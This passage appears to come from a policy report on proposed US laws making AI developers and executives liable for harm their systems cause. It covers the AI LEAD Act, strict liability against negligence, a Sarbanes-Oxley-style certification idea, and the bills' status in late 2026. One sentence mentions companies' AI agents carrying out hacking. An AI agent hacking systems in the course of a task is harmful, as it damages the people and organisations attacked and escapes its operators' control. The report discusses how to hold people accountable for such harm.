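Not every small developer objects. Bria AI, which makes image-generation software, endorsed the AI LEAD Act, as did child-safety groups and the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group whose members would presumably bring many of the lawsuits. Congress could meet most of the objection by limiting strict liability to large developers and leaving everyone else under negligence law. Small developers would then be liable only for harm caused by their own carelessness.

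### Executives, and how far the bills have got

None of the three bills clearly makes an executive personally liable for what her company's AI does. The AI LEAD Act defines a developer as any person, including an individual, who designs, codes, produces or owns an AI system. Read literally, this definition might cover an engineer who wrote part of the model but not the executive who overruled him on whether to release it. A court would more likely read "developer" to mean the company.

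Murphy has said that executives should be punished, possibly with prison, for hacking by their companies' AI agents. But his bill, as reported, covers operators and developers and creates no separate offence for executives. Prosecutors would probably have to show that an executive personally took part in the crime. To make executives liable, Congress could copy the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports and makes knowingly certifying a false one punishable by prison. A similar law could require an AI company's chief executive to certify its safeguards before a test or a release.

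None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) went to a Senate committee in 2025 and gained cosponsors in 2026, including Peter Welch of Vermont (PolicyRisk). Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that Hawley and Murphy had formally introduced their bill, but LaCasse described only a plan to do so. Trahan released her proposal as a draft for discussion. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Supporters of the AI LEAD Act will also need a new lead sponsor, because Durbin is retiring.
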